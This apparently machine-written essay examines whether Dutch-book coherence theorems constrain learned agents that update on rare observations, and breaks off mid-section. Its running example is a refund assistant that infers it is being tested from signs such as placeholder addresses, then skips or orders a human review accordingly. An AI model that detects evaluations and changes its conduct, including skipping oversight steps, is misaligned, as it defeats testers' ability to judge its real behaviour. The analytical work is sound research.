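# Do coherence theorems constrain learned agents that update on rare observations?

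## What do coherence theorems say about updating, and why do rare observations matter?

Coherence theorems in probability theory and decision theory show that an agent whose beliefs or preferences break certain rules will accept a series of bets or trades that each seem acceptable to it but together leave it worse off whatever happens. Frank Ramsey sketched the idea in the 1920s, Bruno de Finetti proved it as a theorem in the 1930s, and later writers extended it from the beliefs an agent holds at one moment to the way it changes them. These theorems describe idealized reasoners with explicit probabilities. Language models get their behaviour from training instead, and it is unclear how far a theorem about changing beliefs constrains them, especially when they update on rare observations.

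The theorems fall into three families. One-time Dutch books concern the credences, or degrees of belief, an agent holds at a single moment. Diachronic Dutch books concern how those credences change when the agent learns something. Money pumps concern preferences among options.

### Credences as prices

If a ticket pays one dollar when a proposition H is true and nothing when it is false, an agent with credence 0.6 in H regards 60 cents as the fair price and will buy or sell at that price. In general, an agent with credence q will buy or sell a ticket with stake S for qS, so the buyer gains S − qS if H is true and loses qS if it is false. The price is fair in the sense that the buyer's expected gain, calculated with the agent's own credence, is zero.

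Suppose that a train will arrive either late or on time, and that the agent has credence 0.6 in "late" and 0.5 in "on time". It will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the train is late, and 50 cents for one that pays a dollar if the train is on time. The two tickets cost 1.10 dollars and exactly one of them pays out, so the agent loses 10 cents either way. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent at its own prices but together lose money in every outcome. If the credences were 0.4 and 0.5, an opponent could buy both tickets from the agent for 90 cents and collect a dollar. The agent avoids a guaranteed loss only if its two prices add up to one dollar, and an opponent can exploit any other prices without knowing anything about trains.

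De Finetti's theorem generalizes the example. As stated in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* (Skyrms, 1993), the theorem is that credences avoid every Dutch book made of finitely many bets if and only if they are finitely additive probabilities. This means that credences are never negative, that certain truths have credence 1, and that the credence in "one or the other" of two incompatible propositions is the sum of the two credences. The "if" half matters as much as the "only if" half, because following these rules would not protect an agent if probabilities were open to Dutch books too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits the "if" half to Lehman and Kemeny, who proved it independently in 1955.

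The agent is sure to lose only if the bets take place. It can decline to gamble, and an opponent who took the wrong side of the tickets would hand it a sure gain. For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the idea that incoherent credences are bad because they lead to losses. A better reading, which goes back to Ramsey, treats the Dutch book as a symptom of inconsistent valuation. The two train tickets together pay exactly a dollar, but the agent values that dollar at $1.10 when it is split between them. This reading suits language models, since people rarely offer them bets.

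Even this reading assumes that a bundle of bets is worth the sum of its parts, which can be false. A traveller who has four dollars and needs two for the bus might accept either of two bets that cost two dollars each, but sensibly refuse to take both. The standard is also severe. If the axioms give every mathematical truth probability 1, then anyone less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem is open to a sure loss, and few would call such a person unreasonable. Someone open to a Dutch book falls short of an ideal, but how much that matters is a separate question.

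### Prices before and after an observation

Consider an assistant built on a language model that handles a company's refund requests. Let H be the proposition that its task environment is a simulation built by testers, with no real customers. Partway through the task, the assistant sees a customer whose postal address looks like a placeholder, an observation we call E. E is a sign of a test, meaning a feature of the input that makes it more likely that someone is evaluating the agent rather than using it for real work.

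Suppose, using invented numbers, that before starting work the assistant expects 10 out of 1,000 tasks like this one to contain such an address. It expects 8 of those 10 to be simulations, along with 42 of the other 990. Its credence in E is then 0.01, and its credence in H is 50 out of 1,000, or 0.05. What should its credence in H be once it has seen the address?

The standard answer is conditionalization. On learning E, and nothing more than E, the agent replaces its old credence in H with its old credence in H given E:

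$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H \wedge E)}{P(E)}$$

Here that is 0.008 divided by 0.01, or 0.8. The assistant should go from thinking a simulation unlikely to thinking it probable.

A called-off bet on H, in which the seller refunds the buyer unless E occurs, connects this rule with prices. Its fair price is the agent's conditional credence in H given E, so before the task begins our assistant should pay 80 cents for a called-off bet that returns a dollar. Once the odd address appears, the bet can no longer be called off and becomes an ordinary bet on H. The updating is coherent if the assistant's price for it is still 80 cents. If the assistant will now pay only 30 cents, an opponent who knows this in advance can use the difference to build a diachronic Dutch book, adding side bets that make the loss certain even if the address never appears.

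David Lewis was the first to argue that an agent that plans to update in any way other than conditionalization is open to a sure loss. In the introduction to *Why conditionalize?* (1999), he recalls writing the argument as a course handout in 1972. Paul Teller published it in 1973 with Lewis's permission and full credit. Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987. He showed that if an agent will update by conditionalization, any payoff that an opponent can secure by betting both before and after the observation could also be secured by betting beforehand alone. De Finetti's theorem, which covers one-time betting, therefore protects the agent in the two-stage case too.

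Skyrms is explicit that these proofs apply in a narrow setting. The agent posts its prices today. Tomorrow it makes one of finitely many possible observations, each with positive prior probability, and then posts new prices according to an updating rule that everyone knows in advance. Coherence is a property of today's prices and the rule together, so a person who wakes up with different opinions has not lost anything just by doing so. The theorem shows that conditionalization is the only coherent updating rule in this setting, but, as Skyrms stresses, it does not show that an agent must have a rule at all.

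A related condition compares today's credence with the credences the agent expects to hold later. In its averaged form, reflection requires that today's credence in H equal the credence in H that the agent now expects to have after learning:

$$P(H) = \sum_r r \cdot P\big(P_{\text{new}}(H) = r\big)$$

An agent meets this condition automatically if it is sure that it will conditionalize and that it will learn either E or its negation. With probability 0.01, the assistant will see the address and raise its credence to 0.8. With probability 0.99, it will not see the address and will lower its credence to 42/990, or about 0.042. The weighted average is 0.05, which equals its current credence. Suppose instead that the assistant foresees moving only to 0.3 on seeing the address. The average then drops to 0.045. An error of fifty percentage points in the response to E changes the average by only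 half a point because the assistant gives E a probability of 0.01.

Bas van Fraassen's original principle, from 1984, is stronger. It requires the agent's credence in H to be r, on the supposition that its later credence in H will be r. Averaging over the possible values of r gives the formula above. Van Fraassen defended the principle with a separate diachronic Dutch book. Rescorla says in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* that most philosophers still find it implausible, since people sometimes know that their future credences will come from misleading or mishandled evidence. In David Christensen's example, a man has just swallowed a drug that will convince him within the hour that he can fly. He should not now raise his credence that he can fly. Similarly, if an assistant had grounds to think that training had left it prone to treat every odd address as proof of a test, it would be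 right to discount its own later conclusion that it was being tested. Reflection is therefore a reasonable check on an agent only when the agent expects its credences to change through learning rather than malfunction.

Money-pump arguments concern an agent's preferences rather than its credences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it starts with A, it will swap A for C, then C for B, and then pay a small sum to get A back, ending where it started but with less money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson defends each axiom of expected utility theory with arguments of this type. They apply to what the assistant does when it suspects a test. How strongly it should suspect one is a question about credences, which the diachronic Dutch book argument addresses.

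### Agents without a declared prior

The agent in Lewis's theorem starts with a single set of probabilities over everything it might observe. After it observes E, its new credence in a hypothesis H is its prior credence in "H and E" divided by its prior credence in E. This is well defined however rare E is, as long as the prior credence in E is positive.

Nobody writes down a prior for a learned agent, meaning a system whose behaviour comes from training on data or rewards. Training adjusts a network's parameters to improve its outputs on the training examples, so an input that appears once in a million examples hardly affects them. The agent's response to that input then comes mostly from what the network learned from similar inputs. That response may be sensible, but no step of ordinary training compares what the agent would have answered before an observation with what it answers afterwards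 and corrects the difference.

In one respect, learned agents fit the theorem better than people do. Skyrms defines an updating rule as a function from possible observations to revised prices. Once training has stopped, a network's parameters determine the probability of each reply to each input. If some of those replies express credences, the network contains such a function, even if nobody intended it. The rule is not written down anywhere, but a tester with access to the model can map it by running the same task with and without the placeholder address and asking each time how likely a simulation is.

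The earlier price is harder to find. A tester can ask the assistant, before the task, how likely a simulation would be if such an address were to appear. But that question is itself an input, and the computation that answers it differs from the one that runs when the address actually appears in a customer record. Rewording the question may also change the answer. If no stable earlier price exists, there are no two prices to compare, and the theorem does not apply. Anyone who claims that a language model updates incoherently therefore has to establish both prices.

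Coherence also doesn't guarantee accuracy. An assistant that would pay one cent for the called-off bet beforehand and one cent for the ticket afterwards updates coherently and can't be Dutch-booked, even if 8 out of 10 tasks with placeholder addresses are simulations. Only evidence about the world could correct its mistaken belief about these tasks.

### Three meanings of "rare"

How much this constrains the assistant depends on the sense in which the sign of a test is rare. The assistant may assign a low probability to seeing the sign, the sign may have been infrequent in training, or it may be infrequent in use.

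In the theorems, P(E) is the agent's credence in E. It sets the size of the loss that Lewis's bets can guarantee, and if it is zero, the formula for conditionalization divides by zero and gives no updated credence. How often the sign appeared in training matters to the causal question of whether anything in the system's history would have made its later price match its earlier one, but this frequency is not part of the theorems. How often the sign appears in use determines how often the system responds to it, and so how much harm or benefit results.

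Any of these quantities can be high while another is low. Developers train assistants partly in constructed environments, where placeholder addresses and suspiciously tidy records may be ordinary, so a sign of a test can be common in training and rare among real customers. A new test suite may use a format that appeared in no training example, and its owners may then run it thousands of times in a week. An assistant that has read a great deal about AI evaluations might assign fairly high credence to meeting a kind of test that its training tasks never included.

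Rarity also depends on how one describes the input. If inputs are described by their exact wording, almost every long prompt is unique and therefore rare in all three senses. "An address that looks made up" is a broader class, which may cover one task in a hundred. Testing a claim about rare observations therefore requires specifying which class it covers.

The assistant described earlier would pay 80 cents for the called-off bet but, on seeing the address, only 30 cents for the ticket. If its credence in E is 0.01, the loss that an opponent can guarantee is small. If such an address appeared in one in a million training examples, the mismatch is unsurprising, and there is little reason to expect more training of the same kind to remove it. But if testers now put such an address in every third task, the mispriced response appears in a third of the assistant's tasks, and a loss calculated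 from its credence of 0.01 is almost no guide to the consequences.

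## How large is the sure loss when the observation is rare?

If an agent's price for a bet will foreseeably change when it makes an observation E, an opponent can buy at one price and sell at the other, but only if E occurs. To make the loss certain, the opponent must spread it over the outcomes in which E does not occur. The opponent can then guarantee a gain equal to the gap between the two prices multiplied by the agent's credence in E. For a rare observation, this is a tiny fraction of the stake.

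### The bookmaker's trades

Let E now be the appearance of a customer record with the name "Test Customer", a rarer sign than the placeholder address, and let H still be the proposition that the assistant's task environment is a simulation. Write e for the assistant's credence in E before the task, p for its credence in H given E at that time, q for its credence in H after seeing E, and d for p − q. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that e is 0.001, p is 0.9 and q is 0.5, so d is 0.4. Before the task, the assistant regards such a record as strong evidence of a simulation, but after seeing one it will consider a simulation only as likely as not.

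A bookmaker who knows this can make three trades, each at the assistant's own price. Before the task, the bookmaker sells the assistant a called-off bet on H for 90 cents. The bet returns a dollar if H is true, and the bookmaker refunds the price if no such record appears. The bookmaker also sells the assistant a side bet at its fair price of d times e, or 0.04 cents, which pays 40 cents (the gap d) if E occurs. If the record does appear, the bookmaker buys the bet on H back for 50 cents. The assistant's net gains, in dollars, are as follows.

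| Trade | E occurs, H true | E occurs, H false | E does not occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called-off bet on H, bought at 0.90 | +0.10 | −0.90 | 0 |
| Side bet on E, bought at 0.0004 | +0.3996 | +0.3996 | −0.0004 |
| Bet on H, sold back at 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | no trade |
| Total | −0.0004 | −0.0004 | −0.0004 |

The general case works in the same way. If E does not occur, the assistant gets its refund on the called-off bet and loses only the price of the side bet, de. If E occurs, it has bought a bet at p and sold it at q, so it has lost d whether or not H is true. The side bet pays d back, less its price, which leaves

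$$-p + q + d - de = -de.$$

If q is higher than p, the bookmaker buys the called-off bet from the assistant and later sells it back at the higher price. The side bet then pays q − p, and the assistant still buys it. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) sets out the general version with all three bets.

Lewis's handout doesn't use the side bet. The bookmaker sells one ticket that pays a dollar if H and E are both true and another that pays p if E is false. Together they cost p, which the agent gets back if E is false, so the pair is equivalent to a called-off bet. The agent breaks even if E does not occur and loses d if it does, which Lewis describes as "a risk of loss uncompensated by any chance of gain". *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability* (2014) calls a set of bets like this a weak Dutch book, because the agent never gains and loses in at least one outcome.

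The side bet makes the loss certain by acting as insurance. It compensates the assistant in the one case where it would have lost 40 cents and charges a premium in every case. Without the insurance, the assistant has a 0.001 probability of losing 40 cents, so its expected loss is 0.04 cents. Buying the insurance doesn't change this expected loss, because the assistant considers the premium fair. A loss that is the same in every outcome must therefore be 0.04 cents. No other side bet on E could remove the factor e.

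De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, derive the same product in a slightly different way. The agent in their example has credence 0.8 in the observation and a credence of 0.5 in another proposition conditional on it, but plans to adopt only 0.4 if the observation occurs. The bookmaker sells it one ticket that pays a dollar if both propositions are true and another that pays 40 cents if the observation does not occur, for 48 cents in total. If the observation does not occur, the second ticket pays the agent 40 cents. If it does, the agent sells a bet on the other proposition at its new price of 40 cents. Either way it loses 8 cents, which is 0.8 times the gap of 0.1 between its conditional credence and its planned one. If its credence in the observation were 0.001, the same gap would produce a sure loss of only 0.01 cents.

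The bookmaker has to know in advance whether the assistant will move too little or too far, since this determines whether to sell the called-off bet or buy it. For the size of the error, a safe underestimate is enough. Suppose the bookmaker thinks the error is 0.3 when it is really 0.4, and sells a side bet that pays 30 cents. The assistant then loses 0.03 cents if the record does not appear and about 10 cents if it does. None of the works cited here discusses this case, but it is relevant to language models, whose answers may vary from one run to the next.

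### Limiting the stakes

The assistant loses 0.0004 dollars for each dollar staked on H, so a bookmaker who wants a sure gain of one dollar needs a stake of 2,500 dollars. The called-off bet then costs 2,250 dollars, and the side bet costs one dollar and pays 1,000 if the record appears. If the assistant had given the record a probability e of 0.5, the same change from 0.9 to 0.5 would have produced a sure loss of 20 cents per dollar staked, which is 500 times as large, and a stake of five dollars would have been enough.

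These figures mean little unless the stakes are limited. Lewis assumes that an agent that finds some bets acceptable also accepts any sum or multiple of them. The bookmaker can then make up for a small e by raising the stake, and can guarantee a loss of any size as long as e is above zero. For this reason *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which looks for Dutch books in the probabilities that language models report, treats them as a "binary diagnostic", meaning that it matters whether a Dutch book exists, but the amount of money has no significance of its own.

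To compare degrees of incoherence, one has to divide the loss by something. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, divide it by the amount that the bookmaker or the gambler has to set aside for each bet, and their later *Measures of incoherence* (2002) compares several such divisors. De Bona and Staffel limit the stake on each bet to 1. They show that the largest sure loss then equals a measure of how far the agent's credences and plans are from coherence. To compute this measure, one finds the probability function that fits the credences and plans with the smallest total error, weighting errors in planned responses by the probability of the observation. For the assistant, the measure is again 0.0004. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) reports that Andrews and Sarkar, who apply Dutch books to language models,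 limit the sum of the stakes instead. This limit is stricter, so it cannot increase the assistant's sure loss.

Whether rarity matters can depend on what the loss is divided by. Suppose the assistant buys a ticket from the bookmaker for 0.09 cents that pays a dollar if H and E are both true, and sells the bookmaker a ticket for 0.05 cents that pays 50 cents if E occurs. If E occurs, the assistant pays out the 50 cents and recovers them by selling a bet on H. It has lost 0.04 cents, as before, but this is now 44 per cent of what it paid for its ticket. The percentage would be the same if e were 0.5, because the loss and the price are both proportional to e.

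Measured this way, the assistant's incoherence looks serious however rare the sign is. But the percentage leaves out the 50 cents the assistant must be able to pay if the record appears. That obligation does not shrink with e, and an agent with little money could not take it on. A limit based on what the agent can afford therefore makes the measured incoherence depend on rarity again.

### The largest loss an agent can cover

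Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, impose a limit of this kind and prove how large the sure loss can be. Their theorem covers any system that makes probabilistic predictions and revises them when data arrive, including the trained models they test. It compares the system's current prediction of a target with its expected future prediction of the same target, which is an average over the possible observations like the one in the reflection formula. The system is coherent, in their sense, if the two predictions are equal. The gap between them, D, is their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event.

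For the assistant, D is simple to derive, although Reason and colleagues do not treat this example. Let r be its credence in H if no test record appears, and assume that it updates correctly in that case. Then

$$D = \big|\,[ep + (1-e)r] - [eq + (1-e)r]\,\big| = e\,|p - q| = e\,|d|.$$

The first bracket is its current credence in H, and the second is its expected future credence. Because H can only be true or false, no other event gives a larger difference. D is 0.0004 with the invented numbers. For the placeholder address, D is the half-point fall in expected credence calculated earlier.

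In this version, the bookmaker uses an ordinary ticket and a contract instead of a called-off bet. Suppose the assistant's current credence in H is 0.05, so its expected future credence is 0.0496. The bookmaker sells it a ticket on H for 5 cents. The bookmaker also buys from it a contract that pays the assistant's price for that ticket after the observation. The assistant considers 4.96 cents a fair price for this contract. After the observation, the bookmaker buys the ticket back at the new price. The assistant owes the same amount under the contract, so the two payments cancel and the assistant loses 0.04 cents overall.

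Reason and colleagues then require that the agent's wealth always cover the largest payments it could owe on everything it has sold, without counting any contracts it holds. Under this rule, the largest fraction of its starting wealth that a bookmaker can take for certain is

$$L_{\max} = \frac{D}{1+D}.$$

The trades just described reach this maximum. If an agent with wealth 1 makes them at stake α, it has 1 − αD left and may owe as much as α. The largest stake it can cover is therefore 1/(1 + D), and at that stake it loses D/(1 + D).

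Reason and colleagues show that no other set of permitted contracts does better by valuing the agent's final wealth using its later predictions, averaged over what it might observe. Under this valuation, the agent's trades after the observation and its earlier bets on the observation itself are fair. A loss can come only from its earlier bets on the target, which it priced using its current prediction. Replacing that prediction with the expected future one changes the value of those bets by at most D times the distance between their best and worst payoffs. If the agent is sure to lose L, it ends with at most 1 − L, and the rule on liabilities then limits that distance to 1 − L. So L is at most D(1 − L), which rearranges to the formula.

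An assistant with 2,501 dollars could therefore face a sure loss of exactly one dollar because of how it responds to the test record. If e were 0.5, D would be 0.2 and the sure loss would be a sixth of its wealth.

This implies an upper bound on the sure loss, though Reason and colleagues do not state it. Since no two credences in H can differ by more than 1, an agent that mishandles only E has a D no greater than e. Its sure loss, as a fraction of its wealth, is therefore always less than e, its credence in E. If e is one in a million, a bookmaker cannot guarantee taking even one dollar from an agent that has a million dollars, however badly the agent responds to E.

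A loss this small gives an agent little reason to change how it updates, but Lewis, like Ramsey, cares about the contradiction in the agent's opinions and not about the money. The size of the contradiction also depends on when it is measured. Before the task, the plan to buy the called-off bet at 90 cents and sell it at 50 if the record appears has an expected cost of 0.04 cents, although the assistant considers each trade fair at the time. Once the record has appeared, the two opinions about what a ticket on H is worth differ by 40 cents.

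### Errors that cancel

Because D compares averages, errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose that the assistant also gives probability 0.001 to a second odd feature, an order total of exactly 1,000 dollars, and is sure that the two features will not appear together. Before the task, its conditional credence in a simulation given such a total is 0.1. When it sees one, it moves to 0.5, as it does when it sees the test record, perhaps because it answers "fifty-fifty" whenever something looks strange. It reacts too weakly to the record and too strongly to the order total, and these errors contribute +0.0004 and −0.0004 to the difference between its current and expected future credences. D is therefore zero, and by the theorem so is the largest sure loss.

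Lewis's construction still applies to each sign separately. The bookmaker sells the called-off bet that depends on the record, buys the one that depends on the order total, and adds a side bet to each. If the stake on each called-off bet is one dollar, the assistant is sure to lose 0.08 cents.

Both results are correct because they concern different sets of allowed bets. Reason and colleagues allow contracts on the target before and after the observation, and contracts on the observation before it occurs. Before the observation, they do not allow contracts whose payoff depends jointly on the target and the observation. This rules out called-off bets, which pay out on H only if E occurs, and Lewis's ticket on "H and E".

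A good reason to leave these contracts out is that many predictive systems give a probability for the target and a probability for the next observation, but no joint probability apart from the one their own updates imply. Reason and colleagues' definition of coherence does not require them to supply one. This helps with a language model, which may have no stable conditional credence to report, because one can compute D without asking for it. Without the contracts, however, one cannot detect errors that offset one another.

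If the assistant has stable joint prices, one can apply the theorem to a larger target, the combination of H with whichever sign appears. The errors then fall on different events, so they can no longer cancel. A direct calculation gives a D of 0.0008, the sum of the two products. De Bona and Staffel's measure gives the same figure if the assistant has prices for H jointly with each sign, because it adds up the errors regardless of their direction.

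A low value of D for H alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent responds coherently to any particular rare sign. The sign may be too improbable for an error in the response to it to show up in the average, or an opposite error elsewhere may cancel that error out. To learn how the assistant responds to the test record, a tester has to compare p and q for that record.

### What the error costs once the sign has appeared

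The sure loss is the amount an opponent can take from the agent whatever happens. It differs from the loss in the event, which is the amount the agent loses by acting on q after E has occurred. The loss in the event need not shrink as e shrinks.

In another invented example, the assistant can send a refund request to a human reviewer at a cost of 60 dollars. If it skips the review, the average cost is 200 dollars when the customer is real and nothing when the task is a simulation, so skipping is cheaper when the probability of a simulation is above 0.7. At the assistant's earlier conditional credence of 0.9, skipping has an expected cost of 20 dollars. But when the test record appears, the assistant moves to 0.5, estimates the cost of skipping at 100 dollars and orders the review. By its earlier standard, it has wasted 40 dollars, and the amount would be the same if its credence in E had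 been one in a million.

If the error is reversed, so that the earlier conditional credence is 0.5 and the later credence is 0.9, the assistant skips a review that it should have ordered. By the earlier credence, the expected cost is 100 dollars instead of 60, so the mistake again wastes 40 dollars, and a bookmaker could guarantee the same sure loss as before. The two mistakes affect people quite differently, though, because the first leads to paying for an unnecessary review while the second exposes a customer to a botched refund.

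The size of the gap does not determine the cost either. A fall from 0.9 to 0.75 would not change the assistant's decision and would cost nothing here, while a fall from 0.71 to 0.69 would change the decision and waste two dollars. Reason and colleagues draw a related distinction when they call a procedure "action coherent" if replacing its current prediction with its expected future prediction would not change what it chooses.

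All of these costs are calculated using the earlier credence, which may be wrong. If half of the tasks with a "Test Customer" record involve real customers, then 0.5 is the accurate figure. In that case, ordering the review saves 40 dollars on average, and the assistant does better by failing to conditionalize. The Dutch book shows that p and q conflict, but it gives no reason to prefer p. Unlike the sure loss, the loss in the event depends on how often such records come from simulations.

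The difference between the two kinds of loss is especially clear when a tester can insert the record at will. If the tester has made all three of the bookmaker's trades, inserting the record gains nothing, because the assistant loses 0.04 cents either way. But if the tester leaves out the side bet, as Lewis did, and then inserts the record, the assistant loses 40 cents per dollar staked, a thousand times as much, and the tester knows this beforehand.

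This is still not a sure loss in the sense of the theorem, since the assistant gave the record only one chance in a thousand of appearing. Lewis requires that the bookmaker use no knowledge the agent lacks, because losing to someone better informed is not a sign of irrationality. This tester could beat even a coherent agent by buying a one-dollar ticket on E for a tenth of a cent and then inserting the record. The tester's control over the record also makes the 40-cent loss certain, but that loss exists only because the assistant's two prices disagree. An agent that conditionalized would sell the bet on H back at 90 cents, and the tester would gain nothing from those trades.

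Testers should measure d itself, because multiplying it by e hides the error they are looking for. They can also insert the record instead of waiting for it to occur naturally. If the assistant's credence of 0.001 matches how often test records occur, observing 100 of them would take about 100,000 tasks, whereas a tester can insert one into each of 100 tasks. But the earlier price of 90 cents was for records that arrive in the ordinary way. If the assistant notices that someone planted the record, it has learned more than E, and a credence of 0.5 might then be the right response to everything it knows. Even an offer to bet on such an unusual record could lead the assistant to expect one.

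Customers can produce the sign as well as testers. If the assistant skips its review whenever it sees a "Test Customer" record, a dishonest customer who discovers this can enter that name and avoid review on as many requests as the company will accept. Coherent updating would not prevent this, because an assistant whose earlier and later prices were both 90 cents would be immune to the bookmaker but would still skip the review.

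## What if the agent had given the observation no probability?

The sure loss equals the gap between an agent's two prices multiplied by its credence in the observation, so an agent that gave the observation no credence faces no sure loss. Conditionalization also doesn't determine the agent's new credences in that case. Suppose an assistant is certain that nobody ever tests it, and then sees a notice that appears only in tests. Let E be the appearance of the notice. Because the assistant gave E no credence, it also gave none to "H and E", whatever H is, so the formula for its new credence in H, P(H and E) divided by P(E), becomes zero divided by zero. This is undefined because any number multiplied by P(E) would equal P(H and E).

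Lewis's bets fail for the same reason. The assistant is certain that the bookmaker will refund any called-off bet that depends on the notice, so every price for such a bet seems fair to it. The bookmaker could still sell it one for 90 cents and buy it back for 50 cents if the notice appeared. But to make the loss certain, the bookmaker must also charge for a side bet that pays if the notice appears, and the assistant will pay nothing for that bet because it has ruled the notice out.

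No other set of bets guarantees a loss either, however the assistant would respond to the notice. If the notice does not appear, the assistant learns only what it was already certain of, so it keeps its old credences. By those credences, every bet it has accepted is fair or favourable. The assistant also gives all of its credence to outcomes without the notice, so its bets can't add up to a loss in every one of those outcomes.

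### Conditioning on a family of observations

An agent that measures a continuous quantity cannot avoid giving zero probability to something that then happens. Suppose the assistant can time the customer database exactly and considers every delay between zero and one second equally likely. Each exact delay then has probability zero, although one of them must occur. Rescorla's *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* covers such cases with an updating rule from Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 theory of conditional probability.

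Kolmogorov defines the responses to all the possible observations together. Let H again be the proposition that the task environment is a simulation, let T be the delay, and write C(t) for the credence that the agent plans to have in H after a delay of t seconds. For every range G of delays, the plan must satisfy the integral formula:

$$P(H \wedge T \in G) = \int_G C(t)\, dP(t)$$

The left side is the agent's credence that H is true and the delay falls in G. The right side is the average planned credence in H over G, multiplied by the probability of G. Two further conditions require the credences planned for each observation to obey the probability axioms and to depend only on what the agent learns. If there are finitely many possible observations and each has positive probability, these conditions reduce to ordinary conditionalization.

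Suppose simulated databases tend to answer faster, and the plan C(t) = 1 − t satisfies the formula. The range from 0.2 to 0.4 seconds has probability 0.2 and an average planned credence of 0.7, so the assistant's credence that the database is simulated and the delay falls in that range is 0.14. If the assistant planned to move to 0.9 throughout the range, its planned credence would be 0.2 too high on average, and a bookmaker could guarantee a gain of 4 cents per dollar staked. Planning to move to 0.9 at exactly 0.3 seconds and nowhere else would change no average and create no sure loss.

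Rescorla proves both directions in general. An agent whose plan violates the integral formula is open to a sure loss. If its plan satisfies all three conditions, any bookmaker who gives it a positive probability of losing also gives it a positive probability of gaining. The proofs assume that the addition rule for credences extends to infinite lists of incompatible propositions, and that some plan meets the three conditions, as one does in practically every application. The bookmaker knows the agent's plan, learns exactly what the agent learns and offers finitely many bets at a time, and the agent accepts any bet it considers fair. The proofs also assume that whatever the agent learns is true. Rescorla (2023) drops this last assumption in *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, so the results extend to an assistant that misreads the clock and becomes certain of the wrong delay.

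The formula constrains averages over a family of possible observations, so it does not fix the response to a single event of probability zero. The same event can even call for different credences when it belongs to different families. Suppose that the assistant times two databases, whose delays are independent and equally likely to take any value up to one second, and learns that the delays are exactly equal. The natural credence that both exceed half a second is 1/2 if the assistant measured the difference between the delays, but 3/4 if it measured their ratio. The reason is easier to see with delays that are almost equal. A difference of less than a millisecond is about as common among short delays as among long ones. A ratio within 0.1 per cent of one allows a larger difference when the delays are long, so it is more common among long delays. Rescorla accepts that conditional probabilities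 depend on the family in this way, though he acknowledges that many philosophers do not.

Rescorla describes a stranger family, in which an agent learns exactly which point between 0 and 1 is the true one, keeps all its old credences and still satisfies the integral formula. The agent then gives zero credence to the point it has just learned. A technical condition on betting strategies in Rescorla's earlier theorem excludes the bet that would seem to exploit this, in which a bookmaker asks the agent for a free ticket on that point. Meehan and Zhang (2020), in *Kolmogorov Conditionalizers Can Be Dutch Booked*, conclude that agents who follow Kolmogorov's rule are open to Dutch books if and only if they are "evidentially uncertain".

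None of this helps the assistant respond to its notice. A language model reads text of limited length, written with a finite vocabulary, so it has only finitely many possible inputs. With finitely many possible observations, one with probability zero contributes nothing to any average, so under Kolmogorov's rule the agent can respond to it with any credences that obey the probability axioms.

### A ranked list of priors

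A lexicographic prior is a ranked list of probability functions. The agent uses the first function until it observes something to which that function gives zero probability. It then moves to the next function on the list that gives the observation positive probability, and updates that one by Bayes' rule. Catonini and Lanzani show in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification* what such a list protects an agent against.

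Their setting has a finite set of states, one of which is true. Each state fixes the objective probabilities of the observations the agent might make, and the agent has credences in the states after every possible observation. At each stage a bookmaker may offer a bet on the state, but not on the observations. The agent accepts only bets that it expects to profit from, so a bookmaker cannot exploit it just by asking it to give away tickets that pay out in states it has ruled out.

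Catonini and Lanzani define two kinds of Dutch book. In a deterministic Dutch book, the agent never gains, whatever the state and the sequence of observations, and loses in at least one case. In an average Dutch book, which they call simply a Dutch book, the agent may gain after some observations. But its expected payoff in each state, calculated with the true probabilities of the observations in that state, is never positive, and is negative in at least one state. Neither definition weights losses by the agent's own credence in the observation, so a loss can count even if it follows an observation the agent had ruled out.

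Their first theorem is that an agent avoids every deterministic Dutch book if and only if it updates by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. It may use the wrong likelihoods, meaning mistaken probabilities for the observations in each state. Equivalently, its credences before an observation must be a weighted average of the credences it might have afterwards. Some weights can be zero, so the theorem allows almost any response to an observation the agent had ruled out. The second, more demanding theorem is that an agent avoids every average Dutch book if and only if all its credences come from a single lexicographic prior, updated with the correct likelihoods. Both theorems assume that the agent gives no credence to a state that its observations have made impossible.

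In the assistant's case, suppose that the notice appears in every test and never in real use. The developer runs some of the tests and an outside auditor runs the others. The developer puts the notice in the assistant's instructions three times out of four, and the auditor does so one time out of four. Otherwise, each puts it in a customer record. The assistant is certain that its task is real, and then it finds the notice in its instructions. It might move to a credence of 0.9 that the developer is running the test and 0.1 that the auditor is, or to 0.25 and 0.75.

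The ratio formula, Kolmogorov's rule and a lexicographic prior all permit both of these incompatible responses. Suppose a notice in the instructions triples the odds that the test is the developer's. If the assistant's second-ranked prior assigns that possibility a probability of 0.75, the assistant should move to 0.9. If that prior assigns it 0.1, the assistant should move to 0.25. Neither theorem favours one of these priors over the other.

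The lexicographic prior does, however, link this response to how the assistant would respond to a notice in a customer record. Such a notice divides the second-ranked prior's odds by three, so an assistant that moves to 0.9 in the first case must move to 0.5 in the second, and one that moves to 0.25 must move to about 0.04. If the assistant would move to 0.9 in both cases, no second-ranked prior with the correct likelihoods could produce its credences, and a bookmaker can profit from it on average.

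The theorems do rule out a third response, which is to keep believing that the task may be real. Suppose the assistant gives real use a credence of 0.5 after seeing the notice. It will then accept a bet that pays two dollars if the task is real and costs one dollar if it is a test. Since the notice never appears in real use, the assistant can only lose, which makes this a deterministic Dutch book. The result depends on the notice appearing only in tests. If customers sometimes paste it into their messages, an assistant that was certain of real use should remain certain after seeing it, because its first-ranked prior gives the notice a positive probability.

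### When the agent is wrong about how signs arise

Now suppose that the assistant's second-ranked prior gives the two kinds of test equal credence, and that the assistant wrongly believes the developer and the auditor each put the notice in the two places equally often. Wherever it finds the notice, it will consider the developer and the auditor equally likely to be running the test. A bookmaker offers it a bet that pays three dollars if it wins and costs two if it loses. The bet is on the auditor if the notice is in the instructions, and on the developer if the notice is in a customer record. The assistant accepts either bet, since each has an expected gain of 50 cents by its own credences.

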